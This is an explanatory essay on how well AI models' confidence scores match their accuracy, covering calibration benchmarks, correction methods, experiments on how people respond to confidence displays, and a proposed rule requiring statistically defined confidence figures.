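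Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence gets an average Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated, though Flash-Lite is also a small model.

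The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the ranking doesn't reflect calibration alone. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 with 70.5% of answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored almost the same with 82.7% right, so the volunteer's confidence figures must have been more informative. Refusals also affected the scores, because the benchmark counted each one as a random guess at 25%. Some OpenAI and older Gemini models refused to quote from books, mostly on copyright grounds.

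Claude Opus 4.6, however, was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the questions meant to be unknowable, the stronger models often stated 25% confidence but were right far more often, so some of those questions were probably easier to guess than intended.

Very small models do worst. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities can also be unreliable as measures of confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on multiple-choice science questions. The model's Brier score was 0.582 using the summed log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, 0.427 using their average, and 0.36 to 0.37 using the model's own judgment of whether its answer was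 true or false. All of these scores are worse than the model would get by always stating 50% confidence.

### What guessing rates measure

The most current figures on leading models come from a different kind of test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of factual questions that a model can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports a "hallucination rate":

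hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

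A hallucination rate of 59% means that the model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not get right, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore got about 12% wrong and did not fully answer the other 9%, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and about 5% wrong. Of the questions each model attempted, Fable got about 13% wrong and Carbon about 7%, a much smaller difference than the one between their hallucination rates of 57% and 11%.

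The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration either, because nobody records how confident the model was in each answer. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right has a hallucination rate of 100%, but if it gives every answer a confidence of 60%, it is perfectly calibrated. Another model might answer 28 questions, get 20 right and decline the other 72. Its hallucination rate is 10%, but if it gives every answer a confidence of 99%, it is overconfident, because 71% of its answers are right.

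*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test as a measure of "knowledge calibration", a looser use of the word "calibration". An engineer would still want to know the rate, because it measures whether a model tends to say it doesn't know or to make up an answer.

### Recalibration

A developer who has tested a display can correct it. In the worked example, software would print 70% wherever the model produced 90%, and 55% wherever it produced 60%. The developer should fit this correction on one set of checked claims and test it on another, because a correction always looks good on the claims used to fit it.

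Temperature scaling is a common correction for token probabilities. A model gives each option a raw score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities, and the correction divides every score by a number *T* first:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Values of *T* above 1 make the probabilities more even. Poelitz and colleagues needed an extreme *T* of 16.5 for GPT-4.1. With only two options, that value would turn a probability of 99.9% into about 60%.

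The correction cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157 but didn't improve discrimination, which went from 0.644 to 0.623. A correction that keeps the scores in the same order can't change how well they rank claims. Here the order changed for roughly a quarter of all pairs of placements, because the software recalculated each probability across whichever of the 24 pieces appeared among the model's 20 most likely tokens.

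Further training can improve both AUROC and ECE. The study of verbalised confidence tested a training method called CalibSFT on questions similar to its training examples. AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.877 with the digit-based score, and ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.097 with the study's version of self-consistency.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a range or a filtered answer with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a system predicts the strength of an alloy from its composition. The developer tests it on 99 alloys of known strength and sorts the errors by size, smallest first. If the 95th error is 12 megapascals, the system extends each new prediction by 12 in both directions, so a prediction of 276 becomes a range of 264 to 288. The range will contain the true strength at least 95% of the time, even if the model's own confidence scores are useless.

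A similar method can filter written answers. The developer collects 99 answers in which people have checked every claim and records the highest confidence score given to a false claim in each answer. The 95th of these scores, counting from the lowest, becomes the cut-off, and the system deletes every claim at or below it. At least 95% of new answers should then contain no false claims. If the model often gives false claims its highest scores, though, the cut-off will be so high that the system deletes nearly every claim, and the engineer may get an empty answer even though the guarantee holds.

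Both guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the test questions, so a range fitted on unwelded alloys has no guarantee for welded ones. Rudner and Toner explain that this assumption often fails in practice and that the failure is often impossible to detect.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If 90% of questions concern common alloys and their ranges always contain the true value, the ranges for rare alloys could miss it half the time and 95% of all ranges would still contain it.

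### When the average hides a failure

Ordinary calibration has the same weakness. Suppose a system assigns 90% confidence to 1,000 claims, 900 about common alloys and 100 about welded joints. If 94% of the alloy claims and 54% of the weld claims are right, then 900 of the 1,000 are right and the label is perfectly calibrated. But an engineer who asks only about welds would see "90%" on claims that are wrong almost half the time.

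Poelitz and colleagues found a similar problem in part of their data. GPT-4.1 was right on only 36.4% of 228 placements from the first two puzzles in one condition. Its stated belief separated right from wrong placements no better than chance in this subset, compared with an AUROC of 0.648 over all placements.

They also tested two ways of making the task harder. Vaguer descriptions made the models both less accurate and less certain, which is how a good confidence score should behave. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the stated uncertainty, because the models were often almost as sure of a wrong piece as they had been of the right one. The similar data sheets for 6061-T4 and 6061-T6 aluminum could cause the same kind of error.

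Training a model to be calibrated doesn't remove the differences between subjects. CalibSFT cut the ECE from 0.305 to 0.182 on questions unlike its training examples, but that was still slightly worse than the 0.176 the model got on familiar kinds of question without CalibSFT. The unfamiliar questions may have been harder, since the gap existed before the training.

A new model version can also make an old test obsolete. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, and by November the rate was back up to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures show how quickly a model's tendency to guess can change, though they don't measure calibration. If a developer displays 70% wherever the old model produced 90%, and the new model's 90% claims are right 88% of the time, the correction makes the display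 less accurate. Recording versions helps. In Parikh's example, the request named "jev-1.13" and the response identified a build dated September 17, 2026.

In a long answer, a reader may mistake each claim's score for a score for the whole answer. As with the AI Overviews, errors accumulate across claims, so ten independent claims marked 90% have only about a 35% chance of all being right. If the errors tend to occur together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed 90%.

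Work that needs every detail to be right requires very high accuracy on each one. One Artificial Analysis test includes 15 questions about each document, and a document counts as correct only if all 15 answers are correct. A model with independent errors would need to be right 99.3% of the time on each question to have a 90% chance of passing.

### How training and grading reward guesses

Models are overconfident partly because developers mostly train them to be right. Rudner and Toner explain that the usual training objective penalises confident errors to some extent, but a model can do well on it without being calibrated. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers.

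Simple grading shows how this could happen. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains by guessing, because declining earns nothing. Suppose a wrong answer instead costs *k* points. Guessing then pays only if *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) is above 0, where *p* is the chance of being right, or

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

The net score on AA-Omniscience sets *k* at 1, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With *k* at 9, the threshold is 90%.

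The choice of *k* can change which model looks better. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, but also got about 2.5 points more wrong. Carbon has the higher net score, but Argon is the better model if one wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as one right answer does good. Weighting errors that heavily seems reasonable for a strap that holds a load.

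A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing but doesn't require a model to report its confidence honestly. Under the Brier score, a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it assigns to being right. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a score based on this principle for decision models. A model earns 50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²) points per question, where *p* is the stated probability and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with an even chance of being right averages 62.5 points if it states 50% and 54.5 if it states 90%.

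Decision models suit this kind of scoring because they choose from a fixed list and give every option a probability. An answer about an aluminium strap isn't chosen from a list, so a grader would first have to split it into claims, get a probability for each and check which are true.

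## Experiments on how people respond to confidence displays

A confidence score has little effect on readers who ignore it or have learned to discount it, whether it is well or badly calibrated. Only experiments with people can show how often readers do either. Most of these experiments use puzzles, trivia or medical images, and none of those described below used technical claims such as the yield strength of 6061-T6 aluminum.

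### Misleading labels and inflated scores

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label matched the accuracy of the advice on eight puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The label was misleading on seven puzzles and "medium" on the other five.

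Advice with a suitable confidence label raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with a misleading label raised it by only 2. Misleading labels caused two kinds of error, and the researchers measured each with a ratio that exceeds 1 when the harmful choice is more common. When people were right and the AI was wrong, the ratio for switching to the AI's answer was 0.46 with a high-confidence label and 0.14 with a low-confidence one. When people were wrong and the AI was right, the ratio for rejecting its advice was 0.53 with a high-confidence label and 5.96 with a low-confidence one. Most people therefore kept their own answer when the AI was wrong, whatever the label, but they also usually rejected correct advice labelled low-confidence.

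Fregosi and colleagues call the suitable labels "calibrated", but even a calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the claims it marks 90%, and each of those errors would count as miscalibrated in this experiment. The 20-point gain is better read as the benefit of showing high confidence when the advice is right and low confidence when it is wrong, which depends largely on discrimination. All participants also saw the same puzzles, labels and advice in the same order, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of the result.

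In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested confidence scores that were too high on average, which are closer to what an overconfident AI system displays. Groups of 30 adults answered 30 school science questions with help from one of two simulated assistants, both of which showed confidence scores between 50% and 95%. One was calibrated and gave the right answer 71% of the time. The other showed similar scores but was right only 64% of the time, so its scores were about 8 points too high. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

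The researchers treated the two assistants as separate settings and didn't test them against each other. The overconfident assistant was also less accurate, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of inflated scores. But it suggests that overconfidence can eventually make people rely on a system too little. Low trust was most common with the overconfident assistant, and people with low trust were the most likely to reject right answers.

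Calibration didn't prevent these errors either. Twenty doctors diagnosed synthetic patients with a calibrated assistant. When their first diagnosis differed from the assistant's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust in it was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The more trusting doctors may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that the system's earlier answers affect how people interpret each new score.

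Changing what people saw alongside the score helped. When trust was low, people rejected fewer right answers if they saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer. When trust was high, they accepted fewer wrong answers if they saw reasons the answer might be wrong. A forced ten-second pause also helped people with high trust. Always showing the supporting explanation worked less well and lowered the doctors' accuracy.

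### Whether calibration itself changes decisions

A score can help people a great deal even if it doesn't directly estimate whether the answer is right. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), participants read an AI's answer to a question about a picture, along with its explanation, and judged whether the answer was correct without seeing the picture. Some also saw a score for how accurately the explanation described the picture, how well it ruled out other answers, or both. Each version had 30 participants per set of questions.

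The most helpful score was the product of the two measures. On one set of questions, it raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over the explanation alone and cut acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4 points. These figures exclude cases where people chose "unsure". The useful scores also did better than random numbers shown in the same way, so people weren't just becoming more careful because they saw a percentage.

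People behaved much the same whether the researchers gave a score its correct name, the wrong name or the name "AI confidence". If readers of technical answers also pay little attention to a score's name, they will treat a 90% probability that a source supports a claim as a 90% probability that the claim is true.

He and colleagues then showed users scores with different calibration errors but described them all the same way. Calibration error explained about 60% of the variance in each of two outcomes, users' accuracy and their over-reliance. These percentages describe differences between types of score, not between people, and the experiment compared only four types. If each type contributed one point to the analysis, a fit at least that close would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

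The scores also differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Across a larger set of 500 questions and three models, the multiplied score had a higher calibration error than the score for accurate description alone (0.184 compared with 0.144). But its average was 0.301 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.115 for the description score. The multiplied score helped people more, so separating right answers from wrong ones may have mattered at least as much as calibration. The higher calibration error doesn't necessarily contradict the 60% result, which uses calibration errors that the researchers recalculated on the 100 questions in the user study.

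*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration more directly and found almost no effect. The researchers showed 150 online workers a model's forecasts of rain and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 decided whether to approve loans. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Different groups saw the model's original probabilities, calibrated ones or altered versions. Calibration did not change the workers' trust in the model, and it did not notably change the correlation between the model's predictions and their decisions.

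Calibration may still matter, for two reasons. First, the original models were only mildly miscalibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans, whereas GPT-4.1's token probabilities in the picture-matching puzzle had an error of 0.442. Second, correlation is a poor measure of the benefit of calibration. If an overconfident model gives rain probabilities of 90%, 70% and 50% for three days, and a calibrated one gives 80%, 65% and 50%, the same three decisions correlate equally well with either set, so correlation can't show whether people cancel too often.

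Nizri and colleagues did find an effect when they adjusted the calibrated numbers for the way people perceive probabilities. They used a formula from prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the displayed probability, *w*(*p*) is how likely the event feels, and γ is 0.71, a value estimated from a survey of Americans. By this formula, 90% feels like about 79%, and 10% like about 17%. A display would therefore have to show about 90% to convey a 79% chance. Numbers adjusted this way correlated more closely with people's decisions in both tasks. Nizri and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI that overstated its confidence led people to make more accurate final decisions.

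These results complicate the case for calibrated displays, because an accurate number may not have the best effect on the reader. But an inflated number would mislead an engineer who used it to calculate, for example, the expected number of wrong values in a table.

### Learning to correct a biased score

People can learn to discount a biased confidence score if they keep finding out when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched brief animations of coloured dots. An AI stated which colour had the most dots and gave a confidence score, and participants judged whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by working out what the scores meant. They got feedback immediately after each of the 50 trials.

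The AI was right half the time in every condition, but the researchers changed how its scores related to its answers.

| Type of score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | People's accuracy, trials 1–10 | People's accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
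| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants who saw overconfident scores initially accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. Average accuracy also improved among participants who saw reversed scores, where higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. But 44% of that group did not exceed 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

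This is strong evidence that overconfidence alone need not mislead people permanently. However, the scores were unusually informative, since someone who knew the best cut-off could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. People who learn from experience to subtract 20 points from every score still can't tell which of two claims marked 90% is wrong. If the scores had separated right answers from wrong ones only as well as GPT-4.1's token probabilities did in the picture-matching puzzle (an AUROC of 0.644), even a perfect learner would have judged only about 60% correctly under similar assumptions.

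Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or absent, as it often is for technical answers. A programmer may find out within seconds that a suggested command doesn't work. But if the AI gives the engineer a yield strength of 276 megapascals and the true value is 240, the strap still holds, because the stress in it is only about 167 megapascals with the bolt hole. The engineer never learns of the error, and this success may even increase the engineer's trust in the system.

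People also have fewer errors to learn from when a system is accurate. In the experiment, each person saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials, whereas a system that is right 90% of the time would give about five. Even an engineer who learned how much to discount a confidence score might have to relearn this after the next model update.

### How experts use confidence scores

Experts may have better evidence about whether an AI's answer is right than its confidence score provides. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer. The tournaments produced 1,440 of these decisions.

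One of the researchers watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised their answers. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, and confidence scores in only 2.2%. Decisions based on confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for those based on the players' own knowledge. The 52.3% figure probably comes from a few dozen decisions at most, and players may have been influenced by scores they didn't mention.

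Confidence scores also only weakly predicted whether teams switched answers. Teams may have been sensible to give them little weight, because the scores were bad. The 16 agents used different models and methods, so 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. In another round, a team correctly chose an answer marked 80% over one marked 95% because the explanation for the lower-rated answer cited the wording of the question. These results don't show that experts would ignore scores that had proved reliable.

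The evidence from medicine is weaker than the published conclusions suggest. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians examined breast ultrasound images, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about 81% of the time. Later stages added the AI's probabilities for healthy tissue, a benign tumour and a malignant tumour. A highest probability below 90% reduced trust by 0.16 points and agreement by 0.19 points on five-point scales, compared with advice that showed no probabilities. Clinicians also took longer over these images. A highest probability of 90% or more had no significant effect on trust, although the paper's summary states that it increased trust substantially.

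Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high scores reduced diagnostic accuracy, which they attribute to over-reliance. Their table lists a drop of 1.5 percentage points with high scores as significant (p = 0.020) but a drop of 8.7 points with low scores as not significant (p = 0.675). That is hard to believe, because the margins of error for high and low scores were similar on the other three measures. If the table has swapped the two p-values, the margins are similar on all four measures. Only the drop with low scores would then be significant, perhaps because images that were hard for the AI were also hard for the clinicians. The accuracy results would no longer be evidence that high scores caused over-reliance. The stages also came in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

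A smaller study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), shows that an AI can give a wrong answer with a low uncertainty score. Five medical experts saw nine images of blood cells, each with an AI's classification and its uncertainty score. Six of the classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with the AI in 12 of their 30 judgements of those six. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent over-reliance.

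However, the researchers had deliberately included three wrong classifications with low uncertainty, so half of the 30 judgements involved a misleading score. No experts saw the images without scores, so the study can't show whether the scores increased or reduced agreement. When the experts then saw which parts of a cell made the AI uncertain, they tended to become less confident in the wrong answers with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for those with low uncertainty, and confidence increased in four cases.

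### Confidence in words

An AI answer conveys confidence even when it has no confidence score, because readers judge it by its wording and length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with written explanations. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's own probability.

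People overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations and were worse than the models' internal probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. An engineer could therefore trust a yield strength more just because the system added a paragraph about heat-treating the alloy.

Participants may have overestimated the models' accuracy more than they would in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, which left the models only 50% to 63% accurate. Someone who expected a model to be right 75% of the time might have been roughly correct about a typical set of questions but too optimistic about this one.

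In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and began them with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer who hides the number therefore still needs a tested confidence score to decide when the text should express doubt.

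Models don't reliably choose such wording. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" often fail to reflect a model's internal confidence, which may also be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

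A hedge can also leave it unclear who is uncertain. "I'm not sure, but welding weakens this alloy" expresses the system's doubt, whereas "It's not clear whether welding weakens this alloy" could mean that metallurgists disagree. A 2024 paper by Kim, Liao and colleagues, cited in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), examined how first-person hedges affect reliance and trust. For technical claims, the first-person form at least makes clear that a better source might settle the question.

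Labels such as "high" and "medium" are easier to test than free wording, but they have no fixed meaning either. Fregosi and colleagues note that some studies treat 75% as high confidence and others as medium. Two products could therefore give different labels to claims that are equally likely to be right.

### Harms that calibration can and cannot prevent

Miscalibration gives readers the wrong idea of how much checking a claim needs. If claims marked 90% are right only 70% of the time, an engineer who accepts them all will accept three times as many errors as the label implies. Underconfidence leads readers to reject or recheck claims they could have used. Correcting the numbers addresses both problems and may also prevent the loss of trust that follows when people discover that a system's scores are inflated.

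Other harms would remain even with perfect calibration. One in ten claims marked 90% would be wrong, and the label would encourage readers to accept those too. Of 100 claims marked 60%, 60 would be right, so a reader who rejected them all would lose 60 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. Better discrimination would reduce these errors, as would a source that lets the reader check the claim. Readers can also perceive an accurate percentage as higher or lower than it is, or rely more on their trust in earlier answers.

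There is stronger evidence that misleading scores cause harm than that scores in general do. In these experiments, only He and colleagues randomly assigned some people to see no score, and in their experiment the useful scores improved decisions. Fregosi and colleagues showed everyone a label, so their results can't establish whether people would have done better without one.

Users' opinions are a poor guide to which displays are harmful. Participants in a study by Fregosi and colleagues rated advice with high confidence as more useful than advice with low confidence (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). Suitable labels scored only slightly higher than misleading ones (2.21 versus 2.09). A company that chose its display by user ratings would therefore have more reason to raise the confidence it shows than to make it accurate.

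## The argument for banning confidence displays unless statistically defined

One way to stop companies from showing misleading scores is to ban confidence displays unless they are statistically defined. To meet that condition, a company must publish the event that a score predicts, the population of claims on which it tested the score, the accuracy it measured and the uncertainty of that measurement. The argument for the ban has six steps:

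1. Readers take a confidence score as the chance that the claim is right.
2. An undefined score doesn't give that chance.
3. Readers seldom get the feedback they would need to correct for the difference.
4. An undefined score therefore misleads them.
5. Withholding the score loses little.
6. Companies should therefore not display a score unless it is statistically defined.

A blog post for product teams, tianpan.co's *The Confidence Score Your Users Learned to Ignore*, makes nearly the whole argument. It advises a team with an untested score to hide it, test and correct it, or replace it with a label such as "confident" or "verify this". The post rejects a disclaimer because readers soon forget it, while the number still influences them.

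Apple gives app developers milder advice. They should check that confidence values correspond to the quality of the results, and if they aren't sure how the two relate, "it's not a good idea to convey confidence to people". Microsoft asks only that designers make a number no more precise than the system's performance justifies. A travel app whose estimates are often ten minutes out, for example, shouldn't promise arrival in 23 minutes. All three address people who build products, and none proposes a law.

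### How well the premises hold

Readers who are new to a system seem to treat its score as the rough chance that an answer is right. Li and Steyvers' participants initially accepted most of the wrong answers that came with inflated scores, and in He and colleagues' experiment a score had much the same effect whatever it was called. Experienced users can behave differently. The trivia teams rarely gave a score as their reason for changing an answer.

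An undefined confidence score may be accurate, but the reader can't know that. Two kinds of score from GPT-4.1 for the same picture puzzles differed by more than 40 points on average, and only one was close to the model's actual accuracy. If a display shows only a percentage labelled "confidence", the reader can't tell which kind it is.

An engineer whose strap holds despite a wrong yield strength may never learn of the error, which fits the claim that readers get too little feedback. The tianpan.co post describes nearly the opposite problem, in which users see a few confident errors and then stop reading the score. Together, the two accounts strengthen the argument, because the score misleads readers unless they discover its errors, in which case it becomes useless to them. But Li and Steyvers' participants, who had immediate feedback, learned to discount inflated scores and kept using them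 well. Programmers often get similar feedback, so the case for a ban is weaker for coding tools than for material properties.

How much readers lose without a score depends on how well it separates right claims from wrong ones. In the earlier example of 200 claims, an engineer who could check only half of them would find seven or eight more errors with the scores than without. The most helpful score in the study by He and colleagues had a larger benefit, raising people's accuracy by 11 points. A company can't know how much its own score helps until it tests the score on checked claims, and by then it has most of what it needs to define the score statistically.

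The argument also depends on whether statistically undefined confidence displays harm readers by misleading them more than removing the displays would. According to the tianpan.co post, an unreliable number leaves users worse off than no number. That is plausible, but most of the experiments can't confirm it because they showed every participant some kind of score or label.

### Google's withdrawn scores

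Google has stopped supplying confidence scores in its search feature for Gemini. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a list called `confidenceScores` held one score, from 0 to 1, for each source attached to a passage of the answer. A higher score meant higher confidence that the source supported the claim. The list is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later, and Google tells developers to ignore it. Google gives no reason in the documentation.

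Google's confidence scores referred to a specific event, whether a source supported a claim, but they would not have met the rest of a statistical definition. Because "higher confidence" indicates only a ranking, a developer could expect a source scored 0.9 to support its claim more often than one scored 0.6, but had no grounds for expecting support nine times in ten. The documentation also doesn't explain whether partial support counted, or which questions Google had used to test the scores.

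If a developer printed a support score of "0.95" beside the yield strength of 6061-T6 aluminum, an engineer would probably mistake it for a 95% chance that 276 megapascals was correct. The same record can also contain a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a web search is to help answer the question. A programmer who displayed that field by mistake would show a number unrelated to the answer's accuracy.

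Losing the scores was a problem for at least one developer. In *When google grounded search confidence search are missing?* (2025), Stanka reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash returned scores on June 16 and none the next day for the same request, although the documentation lists version 2.0 among the models that return them. Stanka had a use for the scores and asked how to get them back. A reply in the thread warned that developers couldn't count on the field and suggested recording each full response to notice when fields appear or disappear.

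None of this shows that Google accepted the argument for a ban. It may have found that the scores were unreliable, took too much computation or were hard to produce with its newer models. But the feature still links passages to sources, so a company can drop the scores and leave readers a way to check claims.

### A rule that could be applied

A workable rule might allow a company to show users how confident a system is in a claim only if the company publishes the six items below and displays the measured result instead of the system's raw score. The example is an imaginary assistant that tells the engineer the strengths of alloys.

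| Required item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event predicted | The strength matches the manufacturer's current data sheet for that alloy and heat treatment |
| Model version | Assistant 4.2, with web search on |
| Test population | Strengths of unwelded aluminium alloys with raw scores from 0.90 to 0.95, one from each of 400 randomly chosen answers to engineers |
| Method of judging | Two engineers compare each value with the data sheet, and a third settles disagreements |
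| Measured frequency | 340 of 400 correct, or 85% (95% Wilson interval: 81% to 88%) |
| Expiry | Six months after the test, or on any earlier change to the model, its instructions or its search system |

The screen could then show "85% of values like this were correct in testing (81–88%)". The engineer could click once to see the other items, but would never see the raw score, such as 0.93.

The Wilson interval is a range for the true accuracy, given the size of the sample. With *n* claims, a measured share *p*, and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

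[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 400, the limits are 0.812 and 0.882. The simpler formula in most textbooks gives nearly the same answer here, but it fails when a small test finds no errors. If all 20 tested claims were correct, it would give an interval of 100% to 100%, whereas Wilson's would run from 84% to 100%.

A company that got 34 of 40 claims right could advertise 85% accuracy, but its confidence interval would run from 71% to 93%. The rule could ban any display whose interval is wider than ten percentage points, which would exclude this one.

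The example takes only one claim from each answer because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, for instance when the model has read the wrong data sheet. If the 400 claims came from 100 answers with four claims each, and the correlation between claims in an answer were 0.5, they would provide only as much information as 160 independent claims. The interval would then widen to 79–90%.

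The test population also limits where the number may appear. If the engineer asks about a welded joint, the assistant must omit the number, because the test covered only unwelded alloys. Companies would probably find this part of the rule the easiest to abuse. They could test on unusually easy questions, or define the population so broadly that good results on common alloys hide bad ones on rare alloys. An outside auditor would need to see the test claims to catch either practice.

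The rule sets no minimum accuracy, so a display of "50% of values like this were correct" would comply. A system that was 85% accurate overall would also comply if it showed 85% on every claim, but that wouldn't help the engineer choose which claims to check.

### How other fields limit statements of confidence

Fingerprint examiners at the US Justice Department already work under a similar rule. The department's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) forbids them to give a statistic or numerical probability "except when based on relevant and appropriate data". They also may not claim 100% certainty or a zero error rate, or cite the number of examinations they have done as a direct measure of accuracy.

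The Department of Justice moved from a complete ban on numerically calculated certainty to a conditional one. An earlier proposal from the department barred any level of certainty that was "absolute or numerically calculated", and another of its texts from before 2020 also barred examiners from presenting their certainty as numerically calculated.

Examiners can still make very strong claims in words. "Source identification" means that, in the examiner's opinion, the probability that two prints came from different sources is negligible. Forensic Resources' *Uniform language for testimony and reporting for fingerprints* says the department's wording limits some past overstatements but still goes beyond what the data support. If a rule for AI covered only percentages, companies could get around it by replacing "97%" with "verified".

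Intelligence and climate reports also use words, but tie them to numerical ranges. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, defines seven levels of likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which shares four terms with ODNI's.

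| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

A claim with an 85% chance of being right is "very likely" on the intelligence scale but only "likely" on the climate scale, so an AI display that uses such words would have to print each word's probability range beside it. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticises a climate report's summary for policymakers for giving the terms without numbers, because readers translate them into widely different figures.

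Intelligence analysts and climate scientists both separate likelihood from confidence. In an intelligence report, confidence refers to the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, and analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University describes how sentences that combined the two confused senior readers. Climate scientists base confidence on how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

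Even trained authors find the distinction hard to maintain. *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that climate authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. AI products make this harder by using "confidence" for what both fields call likelihood. A policy analyst who has learned that "high confidence" means good evidence could easily misread it on an AI answer that cites nothing.

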